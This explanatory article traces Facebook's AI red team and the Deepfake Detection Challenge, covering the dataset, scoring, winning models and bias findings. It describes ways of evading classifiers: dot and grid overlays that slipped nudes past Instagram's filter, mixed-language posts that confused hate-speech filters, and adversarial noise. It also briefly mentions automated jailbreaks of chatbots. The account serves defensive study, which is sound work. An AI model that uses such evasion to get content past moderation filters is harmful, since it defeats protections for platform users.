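# The Deepfake Detection Challenge and the origins of Meta's AI red team

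## How Facebook came to attack its own moderation systems, 2018–2019

The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) was a public contest, held in 2019 and 2020, to build software that could tell genuine videos from deepfakes. In the contest, a deepfake was a video in which a deep neural network had swapped one person's face for another's. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, organised the contest with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, a group of academics and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups.

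The contest's dataset came from Facebook's AI red team, a group that attacked the company's own AI systems as an adversary would, to find their failures first. Before its work on the contest, the team began with the problem of people sneaking nude pictures past Instagram's filters. Some of its members later tested Meta's generative AI, including the Llama language models.

### Integrity work and its classifiers

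"Integrity" is Facebook's name for finding and acting on harmful content, misinformation and manipulated media on its platforms. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer et al., 2020) describes this work from inside the company. A company publishes policies on what people may post and how they may behave, and integrity staff try to enforce them. The policies cover nudity, hate speech, drug sales, child exploitation, fake accounts and many other subjects, and apply to content in more than 100 languages.

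No company could hire enough people to review everything users post, so classifiers screen it first. A classifier is a model that assigns an item to a category, such as "violating" or "acceptable", usually with a confidence score. Rosen (2018) explained in *Using Technology to Remove the Bad Stuff Before It's Even Reported* that Facebook's engineers looked for patterns in posts that users had reported and the company had removed, then used those patterns to teach the software to find similar posts.

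If the classifier's score indicates high confidence that a post breaks the rules, the system may delete it at once. If the confidence is lower, the post goes to paid reviewers, and the network may show it to fewer people in the meantime. Reviewers also receive posts that users report. Halevy and colleagues explained that a missed violation can do serious harm, so the classifiers should flag too much rather than too little and leave the final decision to people.

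Detecting nudity and graphic violence is mostly a computer vision problem, and computer vision had become quite good by then. Halevy and colleagues gave the example of software telling a photo of marijuana from one of fried broccoli, which a person might not be able to do. Video was harder because a system typically cuts a video into short clips, analyses each one and pools the results, so it can miss a single violent clip among harmless ones. Manohar Paluri, a director of AI at Facebook, told VentureBeat that the violent videos still getting through showed that video understanding was "in its infancy".

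Whether a slur is hate speech depends on context, because people also repeat slurs to condemn them or to describe what somebody said to them. In 2018 Facebook had only started to detect hate speech automatically, beginning with languages such as English and Portuguese, and reviewers checked what the software found. Rosen acknowledged that the company often lacked enough training data in less widely used languages.

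The published results still looked strong. Facebook's *How Are We Doing at Enforcing Our Community Standards?* (2018) reported a proactive detection rate of 97% for violent and graphic content, up from 72%. Six months later, Rosen's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) reported rates of 65% for hate speech, up from 24% a little over a year earlier, and more than 95% in six policy areas.

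These percentages are proactive rates, meaning the share of the content Facebook *acted on* that its systems found before a user reported it. If a network holds 400 hateful posts, the software might find 65, users might report another 35, and nobody might notice the other 300. The proactive rate would be 65%, although the software found only about 16% of the hateful posts. Posts that use a trick to get past the software, and that no user reports, don't count toward the rate.

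Facebook had a second measure, prevalence, that could pick up some of those misses. Staff sampled what people viewed and checked it against the rules. For early 2019 they estimated that 11 to 14 of every 10,000 views were of content that broke the nudity policy, and about 25 were of content that broke the graphic violence policy. But prevalence is an average over ordinary traffic, where most people are not trying to fool a filter. Someone has to attack a filter to learn how well it holds up against deliberate evasion.

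### What a red team does

Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022) traces the term "red team" to US Department of Defense simulations in the 1960s. People in cybersecurity later used it for staff who think like intruders and try to break into their employer's systems. Cristian Canton Ferrer, who led Facebook's AI red team, traced the idea further back. His slides for a talk, *Abuses and misuses of AI*, start with the Catholic Church's devil's advocate and go on to the "tenth man" rule associated with the Yom Kippur War of 1973, under which someone must argue against a view that everyone else shares.

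The slides are also the best description of how Facebook's team saw its job. The team was to work out which attacks on the company's AI were feasible, rank them by severity multiplied by likelihood, and persuade each system's owners to take the worst case seriously. Severity included financial loss, leaked data, bad publicity and harm to people. Likelihood depended on how easily an attacker could discover the weakness, what the attack would cost and how much anyone wanted to carry it out. A separate "blue team" was responsible for building the defences.

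### The risk-a-thon and the dotted nudes

Canton's background was in computer vision. According to *Cristian Canton Ferrer*, a profile from the Barcelona university UPF, he worked at Vicon, a motion-capture company in Oxford, from 2009 to 2012, and then at Microsoft Research until 2016. That year he joined Facebook's Community Integrity division and led its computer vision team, which worked on harmful content, misinformation and manipulated media.

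The fullest account of what followed is in WIRED (July 2020). Canton's group built image-moderation filters, and he began to wonder how well they would withstand a deliberate attack. In 2018 he organised a three-day "risk-a-thon" in which people from across the company competed to make its AI systems fail. WIRED described two of the finds. One team showed that mixing languages within a single post could confuse the hate-speech filters, which is not very surprising if the filters had learned mostly from single-language posts. Another team found that laying a pattern over a nude image could get it past the nudity filter.

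Facebook did not treat the second find as urgent. In February 2019, Instagram users started doing the same thing, covering bare skin with grids or dots. Facebook retrained its nudity classifier on images with those patterns, but users switched to other shapes, as The Hustle's *Facebook's plan to crack down on porn* also recounts. According to WIRED, Facebook eventually fixed the problem by placing a second model in front of the classifier. This model detected overlaid patterns and painted them out, using the surrounding pixels as a guide, so that the classifier received something close to the original photo.

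A few months after the February episode, Facebook created the AI red team and put Canton in charge. Facebook's own staff gave this account to a reporter more than a year later. It is slightly flattering to them, since they had predicted the attack, but it also includes the awkward detail that the company knew about the weakness and left it open.

### Why retraining was not a patch

An ordinary software bug is in a specific part of the code. If a login page crashes on very long passwords, an engineer can fix the crash by adding the missing length check. A nudity classifier that misses a nude photo with dots on it has no faulty line to correct. Training adjusted a very large set of numbers until they separated nude photos from the rest, and if few of those nude photos had dots on them, the training didn't determine how the classifier should handle dots. Engineers can add dotted photos and train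 it again, but this only addresses dots, and an attacker can then try stripes.

The change need not be visible. Canton's slides include a well-known example from academic research, in which a classifier labelled a photo "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added calculated noise too faint for a person to notice, the classifier labelled the photo "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

Real attackers rarely use calculated noise. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's experience, cites research on phishing pages that evaded a machine-learning detector. The attackers had cropped images, masked parts of them and stretched logos. Putting dots over skin is a similar technique, and an Instagram user can think of it without knowing anything about machine learning.

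Painting out the pattern was a better fix than retraining because it dealt with a whole kind of attack, but it does nothing about attacks without an overlay. It is not known whether anyone can close such gaps for good. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argued that every machine-learning system of the time was open to adversarial attack. Fortune (2023) quoted researchers, some at Carnegie Mellon University, who had broken the leading chatbots with automated attacks and thought the problem might be inherent in deep learning.

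Ordinary security work, like defending a classifier, never finishes. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team, wrote in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that the two fields share an endless game of cat and mouse. But an engineer can usually close a single software bug and show that it is closed, while someone who retrains a classifier has mostly learned that it now copes with the examples they thought to include. Canton concluded in his slides that nobody can prevent every attack, so a company should build defences that can learn quickly from a handful of new examples. It also needs people who keep producing those examples, which is a reason to have a standing team as well as occasional three-day events.

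### When the team began, and whether it was first

Facebook's AI red team was most likely founded in the spring or summer of 2019. WIRED's account puts the founding a few months after February 2019, and by October the team had produced a dataset of about 5,000 clips. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues, 2019) came out that month, and its five authors, including Cristian Canton, gave their affiliation as "AI Red Team, Facebook AI". Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *BSC appoints Cristian Canton as associate director* (2025) says that Canton created "the industry's first AI Red Team" in 2020, but it is a career summary written more than five years later, so the 2019 byline is better evidence.

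Microsoft's dates also contradict the claim to be first. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that Microsoft officially established its AI red team in 2018, and Siva Kumar, who also calls his team the industry's first, gives the same year. By these accounts, Microsoft was about a year ahead. Both date from 2025 and come from the Microsoft team itself, so they are no more impartial than the Barcelona notice.

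Differences between the two teams' work do little to support Facebook's claim. Microsoft's team spent its early years on conventional security flaws and on evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters an input so that a model misreads it. Putting dots over a nude photo is an evasion attack. Facebook may well have been the first social media company to set up such a team for its moderation systems, but that is a much smaller claim than the one in the notice.

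### The pressure over manipulated media

While Facebook was setting up the team, doctored videos were spreading on its network. Fortune (2020) cites two examples that went viral in 2019. The first was a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, altered to make her seem drunk. Facebook refused to take it down, and later said it had been too slow to limit the video's spread, according to BNN Bloomberg (2020). The second was a deepfake of Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which two artists posted on Instagram that June and which the company also left up.

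Whoever made the Pelosi video used ordinary editing and no AI, so it was not a deepfake. That distinction mattered under the policy on manipulated media that Facebook announced on 6 January 2020. *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2020) quotes the policy's two conditions for removing a video. The video had to be the product of AI or machine learning, and it had to have been edited, in ways an average person would not notice, so that it would probably mislead viewers into thinking the subject had said words they never said. Parody and satire were exempt.

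The Pelosi video met neither condition. She had said the words, and no AI was involved, so the new rule would have left the year's most notorious example online. *Facebook Announces Deepfakes Ban* (2020), from the US privacy group EPIC, pointed out that the ban came just before a House hearing on online deception and still allowed simpler kinds of manipulation. Other critics, in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces new policy on deepfakes & other manipulated media* (2020), argued that these simpler edits made up most of the manipulated media on the platform, and that Facebook's fallback of outside fact-checkers and warning labels worked too slowly. EPIC added that 96% of deepfakes online were pornographic videos of women who had not consented.

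To enforce the second condition at scale, Facebook would need software that could recognise AI-made video, and no good software for this existed. The company had already decided to hold a public contest, announced in September 2019, to encourage its development, and the new red team took responsibility for the contest's dataset.

Deepfakes do not appear to have been Facebook's original reason for setting up the team. The risk-a-thon took place in 2018, before the Pelosi video appeared, and WIRED names the incident with the dots as the prompt. Later profiles can leave a different impression. RSA Conference's *Cristian Canton*, for example, describes the team as studying weaknesses related to misinformation and election interference, but the profiles fit the team's later work better than the reason Facebook set it up. The uproar over the Pelosi video may still have helped Canton win support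 for the team, since the video appeared in May 2019, quite possibly in the weeks when Facebook was forming the team.

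## Building the contest and its dataset, 2019

At a meeting between its red team and Mike Schroepfer, its chief technology officer, in the spring of 2019, Facebook decided to hold the contest. About a year later, Schroepfer described the meeting on Facebook's technology site. The group had been discussing how people were using the latest advances in AI research to make deepfakes, while researchers weren't spending time on tools to detect them. A contest would give researchers a stronger incentive to work on detection. If Schroepfer remembered the season correctly, the red team already existed that spring.

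Canton doubted published claims that detectors had reached 99% accuracy. His doubt was reasonable, because researchers had mostly tested detectors on small datasets. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) compared the earlier datasets in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* and found none that clearly showed more than 100 people. A detector can do well on such a dataset by learning the quirks of those faces, then fail on other people's faces.

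In September, Schroepfer told journalists that deepfakes were not yet causing Facebook much trouble, but that the past few years had taught the company to worry about things before they happened (Kahn, 2019, *Alarmed By Deepfake Videos, Facebook Creates Contest to Detect Them*). He didn't expect anyone to build a perfect detector, but he hoped to make it harder and more expensive to produce a deepfake that could escape detection.

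### Partners, money and dates

Facebook paid for most of the project. On 5 September 2019, it announced that it was committing more than $10 million to the effort, including the dataset, research grants and prizes (Facebook, 2019). The prizes totaled $1 million, with $500,000 for the winner, according to Computing's *Facebook asks users for help in spotting deepfakes*.

The Partnership on AI oversaw the contest through a new Steering Committee on AI and Media Integrity. Its first members included the human rights group WITNESS, First Draft (which worked on misinformation), XPRIZE (which runs prize contests), the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, The New York Times, Microsoft and Facebook. The Partnership promised that the committee and associated organisations would oversee the contest independently, including its governance and scoring. This overstated their independence, because Facebook sat on the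 committee, paid for the contest, made the data and planned to enter a team, although that team could not win a prize.

According to Partnership on AI's *On AI & Media Integrity*, the committee helped shape the scoring, the leaderboard, the entry requirements and the terms of access to the finished models. Access was a difficult question because journalists and fact-checkers needed good detectors, but someone making deepfakes could use the same detectors to check whether a fake would be caught. Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* (2019) says the organisers let entrants keep their models private, but only those who agreed to open-source their work could win a prize.

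The committee later favoured a slower release of detection code, giving it to selected parties at once and to everyone else after 6 to 12 months, so that defenders would have a head start. Leibowicz (2020) announced this and the committee's other recommendations on 12 March 2020 in *A Report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge*, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020) describes them. The committee also wanted organisers to hold such contests often, spend some of the prize money on making the tools usable by non-technical people, and consult outside groups early. The contest had less than three weeks left by then, so the advice was mainly useful to organisers of future contests.

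Microsoft was a partner from the first announcement, but Facebook's announcements don't mention any specific money, data or computing that it contributed. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, joined in October. Facebook (2019) listed AWS's contribution as up to $1 million in computing credits, technical support, and an offer to host entrants' models after the contest. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning competitions, hosted the contest and its leaderboard.

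Feedback on the design came from experts at eight universities: Cornell Tech, MIT, Oxford, UC Berkeley, Maryland, Albany, the Technical University of Munich and Naples Federico II. Facebook released a preview of the data on 21 October, and Canton and Laura Leal-Taixé of Munich were to chair a working session on it at a computer vision conference in Seoul the following week. The contest opened on 11 December 2019 and closed on 31 March 2020. Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) dates the testing of entries to April and May and the results to 12 June.

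### Filming the actors

Earlier researchers had often taken their footage from YouTube without the consent of the people in it. Facebook wanted footage of people who had agreed to the alterations, so the organisers used a vendor to hire actors (VentureBeat, 2019). Strickland (2019), in *Facebook AI Launches Its Deepfake Detection Challenge*, described actors standing in bedrooms, hallways and backyards, talking to a webcam or phone about junk food or arts education. They had to agree to let Facebook put their faces on other people's heads.

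Each of the 3,426 paid actors spoke for roughly 15 minutes, which produced 48,190 videos, or more than 38 days of footage. The actors had no professional lighting or makeup because the team had in mind deepfakes that target private people, who are more likely to appear in everyday settings than official ones.

Only 960 of the actors appear in the finished dataset, which Dolhansky and colleagues attributed to a shortage of time and computing power. At the launch, the actors were about 54% female and 46% male, a more balanced group than in the October preview, where about 74% were female and 68% were white.

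### Swapping the faces

Most of the fakes were made with a face-swap autoencoder, the kind of model behind most public deepfakes at the time. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a picture of a face into a compact set of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from those numbers. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt picture closely matches the original.

To swap the faces of two people, say Ann and Bea, the program trains one encoder on both of them but gives each her own decoder. The encoder has to work for both faces, so it tends to capture features they share, such as the angle of the head and the lighting. Each decoder learns what its own person looks like. The program then runs each frame of Bea's video through the shared encoder and then Ann's decoder, which produces Ann's face at Bea's angle and in Bea's light.

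The drawback is that each pair of people needs its own model, which takes about a day to train on one graphics processor (GPU). An initial group of 857 actors contained more than 360,000 possible pairs, which would have taken one GPU almost 1,000 years. Instead, the team paired actors who looked alike, which also tended to give better swaps, and trained models for 6,683 pairs. This took 18 GPU-years, equivalent to a little over eight days on about 800 GPUs running at once.

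The team used four other methods for the remaining swaps. One, the morphable mask, located landmarks such as the corners of the eyes in both faces and warped one face to fit the other. Single frames looked convincing, but the face jumped about when the video played. The contest counted these videos as fake, even though the method involved no machine learning and so its output did not meet the contest's own definition of a deepfake.

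The other methods used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the first to improve. Neural Talking Heads could animate a person from a few pictures. FSGAN worked well on heads at extreme angles but poorly in dim light. StyleGAN gave the worst results, often with eyes that pointed in different directions. The team deliberately included some weak methods because many people who make deepfakes put little effort into them.

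Facebook's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) lists eight "facial modification algorithms", but that count includes the autoencoder twice, at different resolutions, as well as a sharpening filter and a voice changer. Under the contest's rules, a clip with a real face and an artificial voice counted as real.

Each method produced a small square picture of a face, which the team then put back into the original frame. They cut the face out with a mask that included the forehead, because many off-the-shelf tools stop at the eyebrows and can leave a person with two pairs of eyebrows. They blended the new face into the frame only along the edge of the mask, because blending the whole face would often have produced an average of the two people.

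### What the contestants could not see

The team put different actors in each set, so a model could not score well on the test clips by remembering faces from training.

| Set | Clips | Fakes | Actors | Swap methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119,154 | 100,000 | 486 | Autoencoder, morphable mask, Neural Talking Heads, FSGAN |
| Public test | 4,000 | 2,000 | 214 | The same four, plus StyleGAN |
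| Private test, filmed half | 5,000 | 2,500 | 260 | The same four |
| Private test, internet half | 5,000 | 2,500 | None | Unknown |

Contestants could download the training clips with their labels. They could not download the public test set, but they could see their models' scores on it on the leaderboard. A team could therefore submit many versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, which might work well on those 4,000 clips but poorly on others. The private test set, also called the black box set, guarded against this because contestants got no scores from it during the contest. Each team could choose two submissions for the final test, and each submission had 90 hours to process all 10,000 clips on a single GPU.

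Dolhansky and colleagues reported that 79% of the test clips also had at least one augmentation, which is a change such as blur or overlaid text, while the training clips had none. About 70% of the test clips had a change to the picture or sound as a whole, such as rotation, lower resolution or missing audio, and about 30% had something laid over them. The 79% figure is consistent with the team applying the two kinds independently.

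The team used several augmentations only in the private set, including conversion to grayscale, a dog mask, a flower crown and moving dots. The dots closely resembled the trick that had beaten Instagram's nudity filter. Hampel-Arias and Lomnitz, who entered the contest, wrote in *DeepFake Detection Challenge* that the organisers kept the details of the swap methods and augmentations hidden until it was over.

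The team also set a trap for contestants who trained on YouTube data, which the rules did not allow. It stamped the logos of deepfake YouTube channels onto genuine clips only, so a model trained on videos from those channels might mistake the clips for fakes. Facebook added makeup tutorials and paintings as well, which could confuse even a detector trained within the rules.

All this made for a demanding test of unfamiliar faces, footage and disguises, but a weaker test of unfamiliar ways to make a deepfake. Every swap method in the filmed half of the black box set had already appeared in training, although Facebook presented the set as a test of new or unfamiliar techniques. The team had kept only one method, StyleGAN, out of the training data, and it appeared only in the public test set. Any new technique therefore had to come from the internet half, and many of those fakes were probably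 made with autoencoders too, since most public deepfakes were.

The attacks in the private test set were also fixed in advance, so nobody could change them in response to a detector. Someone trying to get a video past Facebook can fail, change the video and try again, as the Instagram users had done with their photos. The steering committee's recommendations included exercises between red and blue teams, which would come closer to a real attack.

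### Scoring when fakes are rare

Each model estimated the probability that a clip was fake, and the contest scored these estimates by log loss. The penalty for each clip is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The final score is the average penalty, so lower is better. The penalty is about 0.01 when *p* is 99%, 0.693 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%. A model can therefore score 0.693 by answering 50% every time, and a few confident mistakes can make a good score much worse.

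Log loss on these test sets does not account for how rare deepfakes are. Half of the test clips were fake, but Dolhansky and colleagues thought fewer than one video in a million might be fake in realistic traffic. At that rate, even a very accurate detector will flag far more real videos than fake ones. "It is the false positives that kill you," Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University, told Skibba (2020) in *Accuracy Eludes Competitors in Facebook Deepfake Detection Challenge*.

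The red team had tackled this problem in October 2019. In the paper that accompanied the preview dataset, Dolhansky and colleagues defined *weighted precision*, a rough estimate of the share of flagged videos that would really be fake in ordinary traffic:

wP = TP / (TP + αFP)

TP (true positives) is the number of fakes the detector flags, and FP (false positives) is the number of real clips it flags by mistake. The factor α is the ratio of real videos to fakes in ordinary traffic, divided by the same ratio in the test set. If the test set has equal numbers of real and fake clips, α is the number of real videos per fake in traffic.

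Suppose a test set has 1,000 fakes and 1,000 real clips, and a detector flags 900 of the fakes and 10 of the real clips. Its ordinary precision is 900/910, or 0.989. With α at 100, each false alarm counts 100 times, so weighted precision is 900/(900 + 1,000), or 0.474, and more than half of the flagged videos would be real. With α at 1,000,000, weighted precision falls to about 0.00009, and reviewers would have to check about 11,000 flagged videos for every fake they found.

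In the preview paper, the team used this measure to test three existing detectors. The preview dataset had 5,244 clips of 66 actors, with fakes from two methods that the team did not identify. One detector, TamperNet, was a small network that looked for low-level signs of editing, such as pasted objects. The other two were versions of XceptionNet, a larger network that other researchers had trained on an earlier face-swap dataset. One examined only the face and the other examined the whole frame. The team set the detectors' thresholds to maximize weighted precision, with α at 100. The paper gives weighted precision as a logarithm, which the table converts to an ordinary proportion.

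| Detector | Precision | Share of fakes caught | Weighted precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TamperNet | 0.833 | 3.3% | 0.048 |
| XceptionNet (face) | 0.930 | 8.4% | 0.118 |
| XceptionNet (full frame) | 0.784 | 26.8% | 0.035 |

The face version of XceptionNet had an ordinary precision of 93%, meaning that 93% of the clips it flagged were fake, but it missed more than nine fakes in ten. In traffic with fakes 100 times rarer than in the preview data, only about 12% of its flags would have been right, or about 5% when the team set it to catch half of the fakes. None of the three detectors had trained on the DFDC data, which made the test hard, but Facebook would have faced the same difficulty if it had used a published detector on its own videos.

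The contest ranked its entrants by log loss instead of weighted precision because, as Dolhansky and colleagues explained, weighted precision can be extremely small and somewhat noisy. In the example above, with α at 100, a detector that catches 900 fakes scores 1.0 if it flags no real clips, 0.9 if it flags one, and 0.474 if it flags ten. A few awkward clips could therefore have decided who won $500,000. Log loss gives a steadier ranking because it uses the model's answer on every clip, and the organisers only needed to know which models were better than others.

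In March 2020, the steering committee recommended scoring rules that account for how rare fakes are. After the contest, the team reported weighted precision for the submitted models, but again set α at 100. They had suggested in the preview paper that a realistic value might be 40 million.

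## What the contest found, and how it has held up

The contest drew 35,109 models from 2,114 teams. Selim Seferbekov, an engineer from Belarus, won the $500,000 first prize with a model that scored 65.18% on the private test set. The leading model on the public test set had scored 82.56%, according to Facebook.

These two figures come from different models. The 82.56% belonged to the model that led the public leaderboard, where Seferbekov ranked fourth, and the 65% was the score of Seferbekov's model. People often misread them as one model's accuracy falling from 82% to 65% on new videos. Input's *are humans better than ai at detecting deepfakes*, for example, credits Seferbekov's model with both scores.

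### What the percentages measured

Facebook called these figures "accuracy" when it announced the results, but "average precision" on the dataset page it posted two weeks later. Accuracy is the share of clips that a model classifies correctly. Average precision depends only on how a model ranks the clips from most to least suspicious, and is high if the fakes are near the top.

Facebook's 65.18% was probably the geometric mean of the probabilities that Seferbekov's model gave to the correct answers. This mean can be calculated from log loss, the score that decided the contest. Seferbekov's log loss was 0.42798, and raising *e* to the power of −0.42798 gives 0.6518, which matches Facebook's figure to the last digit. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 65.18% on every clip would have the same log loss, but it would classify every clip correctly.

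If the figure did come from this calculation, it doesn't measure how many clips the winner got right. The same applies to Facebook's statement that no entrant reached 70% accuracy. Later researchers have still repeated the 65% as an accuracy, and some have compared human performance with it.

### Filmed clips and internet clips

Dolhansky and colleagues reported the winners' log loss separately for the filmed half of the private test set and the internet half. A lower log loss is better, and guessing 50% for every video would score about 0.693.

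| Team | Public rank | Whole private set | Filmed clips | Internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.4279 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 |
| WM | 37 | 0.4284 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 |
| NTechLab | 6 | 0.4345 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.4347 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.4371 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 |

Seferbekov's 0.1983 on the filmed clips converts to 82.0%, almost the same as the public leader's 82.56%. His 0.6605 on the internet clips converts to 51.7%. New actors and new disguises, such as the dog mask, therefore affected the best models very little, and nearly all of the apparent fall came from the internet clips. NTechLab had the best score of the five on the filmed clips and the worst on the internet clips, where answering 50% every time would have scored better.

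Dolhansky and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a detector trained only on the DFDC could generalise to real deepfakes. On the internet clips alone, the best models reached an average precision of 0.753, compared with about 0.5 for a random ordering. Their best AUC was 0.734, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real video.

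These results show that some of what the models had learned carried over to videos from the internet, which is compatible with the poor log loss. A detector can rank most fakes above most real videos and still make far too confident predictions. That overconfidence worsens its log loss but doesn't affect its average precision.

The models hadn't learned enough for a platform to rely on. When Seferbekov's model was set to catch a tenth of the internet fakes, 98% of the clips it flagged were fake. When it was set to catch nine tenths, the share fell to 54%, barely better than flagging everything. Even the 98% depends on half the clips being fake. If fakes were 100 times rarer relative to real videos, it would drop to about a third.

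Dolhansky and colleagues also found that, across all submissions, models that did well on the filmed clips tended to do well on the internet clips. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 40% of submissions had a worse log loss than a constant 50% guess, and the gap between models that worked and models that didn't can produce a correlation by itself. Among the five winners, the two with the worst log loss on filmed clips had the best log loss on internet clips.

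### How the winning models worked

The winners started with networks that other researchers had trained to recognise images, then trained them further on the contest's clips. Seferbekov's program located the faces in a sample of frames and passed them to EfficientNet B7, a large image-recognition network. WM's entry also worked frame by frame. (Facebook said in its announcement that all the winners used EfficientNet, but Dolhansky and colleagues list a different network, Xception, for WM.) NTechLab combined several EfficientNets. The teams in fourth and fifth place added networks that examine a series of frames together and can pick up changes over time, but they still ranked below the two teams that judged frames separately.

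Several winners hid parts of the faces during training. A network trained only on whole faces may come to depend on one giveaway, such as a badly drawn mouth, or may memorise the actors. If the mouth is sometimes hidden, the network has to learn other signs as well. NTechLab used mixup, a method that blends training images. In the version Facebook described, a program blends a real face with a fake one and the network has to estimate the proportions.

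None of the top models used traditional digital forensics, such as checking for the noise pattern that a camera's sensor leaves in its footage. Facebook wasn't sure whether such methods were useless for this task or just uncommon among entrants.

The contest also showed the red team which disguises worked. Blurred, rotated and mirrored clips caused the detectors little trouble, probably because contestants commonly make these changes to their training data. The hardest overlay was the flower crown, although it covers only part of the forehead. The dog mask was one of the easier ones, even though it covers the nose and mouth. Dolhansky and colleagues, who had designed the test, found this surprising.

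After the contest, and before the winners' code became public, Facebook had researchers at the University of Oxford, the National University of Singapore and the Technical University of Munich attack the winning models. Using different techniques, they got the models to accept fakes as real and to flag real videos as fake. They presented the work at a media forensics workshop that June. Facebook's announcement doesn't give success rates or say how much the attackers knew about the models, so it is hard to tell how worrying the results were. Unlike the contest's fixed disguises, these attacks could target a particular detector. But they came too late to affect the ranking, so building a model that could withstand them didn't help a team in the contest.

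### The team that lost first place

Seferbekov took first place on the private test set after the organisers disqualified the best submission from the original leader, a team called All Faces Are Real. They objected to the team's training data, which included faces from YouTube videos that the uploaders had released under a Creative Commons licence allowing commercial use.

The team explained its case on Kaggle's forum. The rules required outside data to be public and available to every contestant, and the team believed its data qualified. The organisers then asked the team for permission from each person who appeared in the videos. The team had no way to identify these people, and argued that the requirement came from a separate part of the rules, about the documentation that winners had to hand over.

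The organisers held that winners needed the consent of anyone shown in their material. A Creative Commons licence deals with copyright, and an uploader can't use one to consent for everyone in the video. Facebook had hired its own actors to avoid this problem. Dolhansky and colleagues later wrote that the contest's policies allowed some outside data, but not YouTube data.

The organisers had a good principle, but they should have made a condition that could decide who received $500,000 impossible to miss. Facebook's position was also a little awkward, because some people in the private test set's internet deepfakes had probably not agreed to appear in them, though Facebook released only the filmed half. All Faces Are Real finished seventh with a log loss of 0.445, presumably with the other of its two final submissions.

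### Darker skin

*Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the winning models worked equally well for everyone. Most of these researchers were current or former members of the red team. Their dataset, Casual Conversations, contains more than 45,000 videos of 3,011 paid participants, who reported their own age and gender. Eight raters judged each person's skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from Type I (very pale) to Type VI (very dark).

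Facebook had built much of the private test set from these videos, so the researchers could match their labels to 4,945 of the test clips. All five winners did worse on the darkest skin (Type VI) than on the lightest (Type I). Seferbekov's log loss rose from 0.147 on Type I to 0.265 on Type VI, and NTechLab's rose from 0.142 to 0.209. The Medics had the smallest increase, from 0.164 to 0.219, and their model did slightly worse on Type III than on Type VI.

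All five models mislabelled the same 38 real clips as fake. Half of these clips showed people with Type V or VI skin, who make up about a third of the full dataset. The sample is small, but the error is serious. If a platform used such a detector, dark-skinned people would be more likely to have their genuine videos labelled as fake.

Hazirbas and colleagues suggested several possible causes, including an imbalance in the rest of the contest's footage and the way teams sampled their training images. Contestants had no skin-tone labels, so they couldn't easily have checked for the problem. Facebook had tried to make the cast diverse, but this was evidently not enough to make the detectors fair.

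### People against the winning model

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) compared Seferbekov's model with ordinary people. In the main experiment, participants watched one video at a time and moved a slider to show how confident they were that it was real or fake. The researchers drew 50 videos, half of them fake, at random from the contest's test data. They recruited 304 people, and another 9,188 found the study's website on their own.

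| | Clips judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Recruited participants, individually | 66% |
| Visitors to the site, individually | 69% |
| Recruited participants, answers averaged for each clip | 76% |
| Visitors, answers averaged for each clip | 80% |
| Seferbekov's model | 80% |
| Recruited participants, after seeing the model's answer | 73% |

People and the model were about equally good at recognising real videos, but the model caught 84% of the fakes, compared with 57% for recruited participants.

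The model's predictions helped people on average, but they could also mislead. The researchers separately showed participants lip-synced deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un. The model gave the Putin video an 8% chance of being fake and the Kim video a 2% chance. After participants saw these estimates, the share who correctly identified the fake fell from 70% to 55% for Putin and from 56% to 34% for Kim. The model had been trained on face swaps and had no information about who the two men were, whereas participants could consider whether Putin would say such a thing in English.

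A further test used altered videos. Turning a clip upside down lowered the model's accuracy by 12 percentage points and that of recruited participants by only 4. Covering the eyes lowered participants' accuracy by about 4 points but had almost no effect on the model, possibly because Seferbekov had trained it on faces with missing parts.

In an earlier experiment, 82% of participants beat the model, but the comparison was unfair. These participants saw a real clip and its fake version side by side and only had to pick the fake. The researchers compared their scores with the model's 65%, which they described as its accuracy on 4,000 held-out videos. That figure came from the private set, which included internet clips, and was probably not an accuracy. The 80% from the main experiment is a much better guide to how the model did on Facebook's own clips.

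Other comparisons have favoured people, partly because the detectors had never trained on the contest's data. Korshunov and Marcel (2020), in *Deepfake detection*, showed 120 DFDC clips to 60 people at a Swiss research institute. The group's AUC was 0.87, better than two types of detector that had been almost perfect on the datasets they trained on. But people recognised the most convincing fakes only 24.5% of the time, and the detectors often missed fakes that people found obvious.

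All of these participants knew they were looking for fakes. Someone scrolling through Facebook is more like the viewers tested in *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), who did not know this and scored 51%, about the same as chance.

### The dataset and the detectors since

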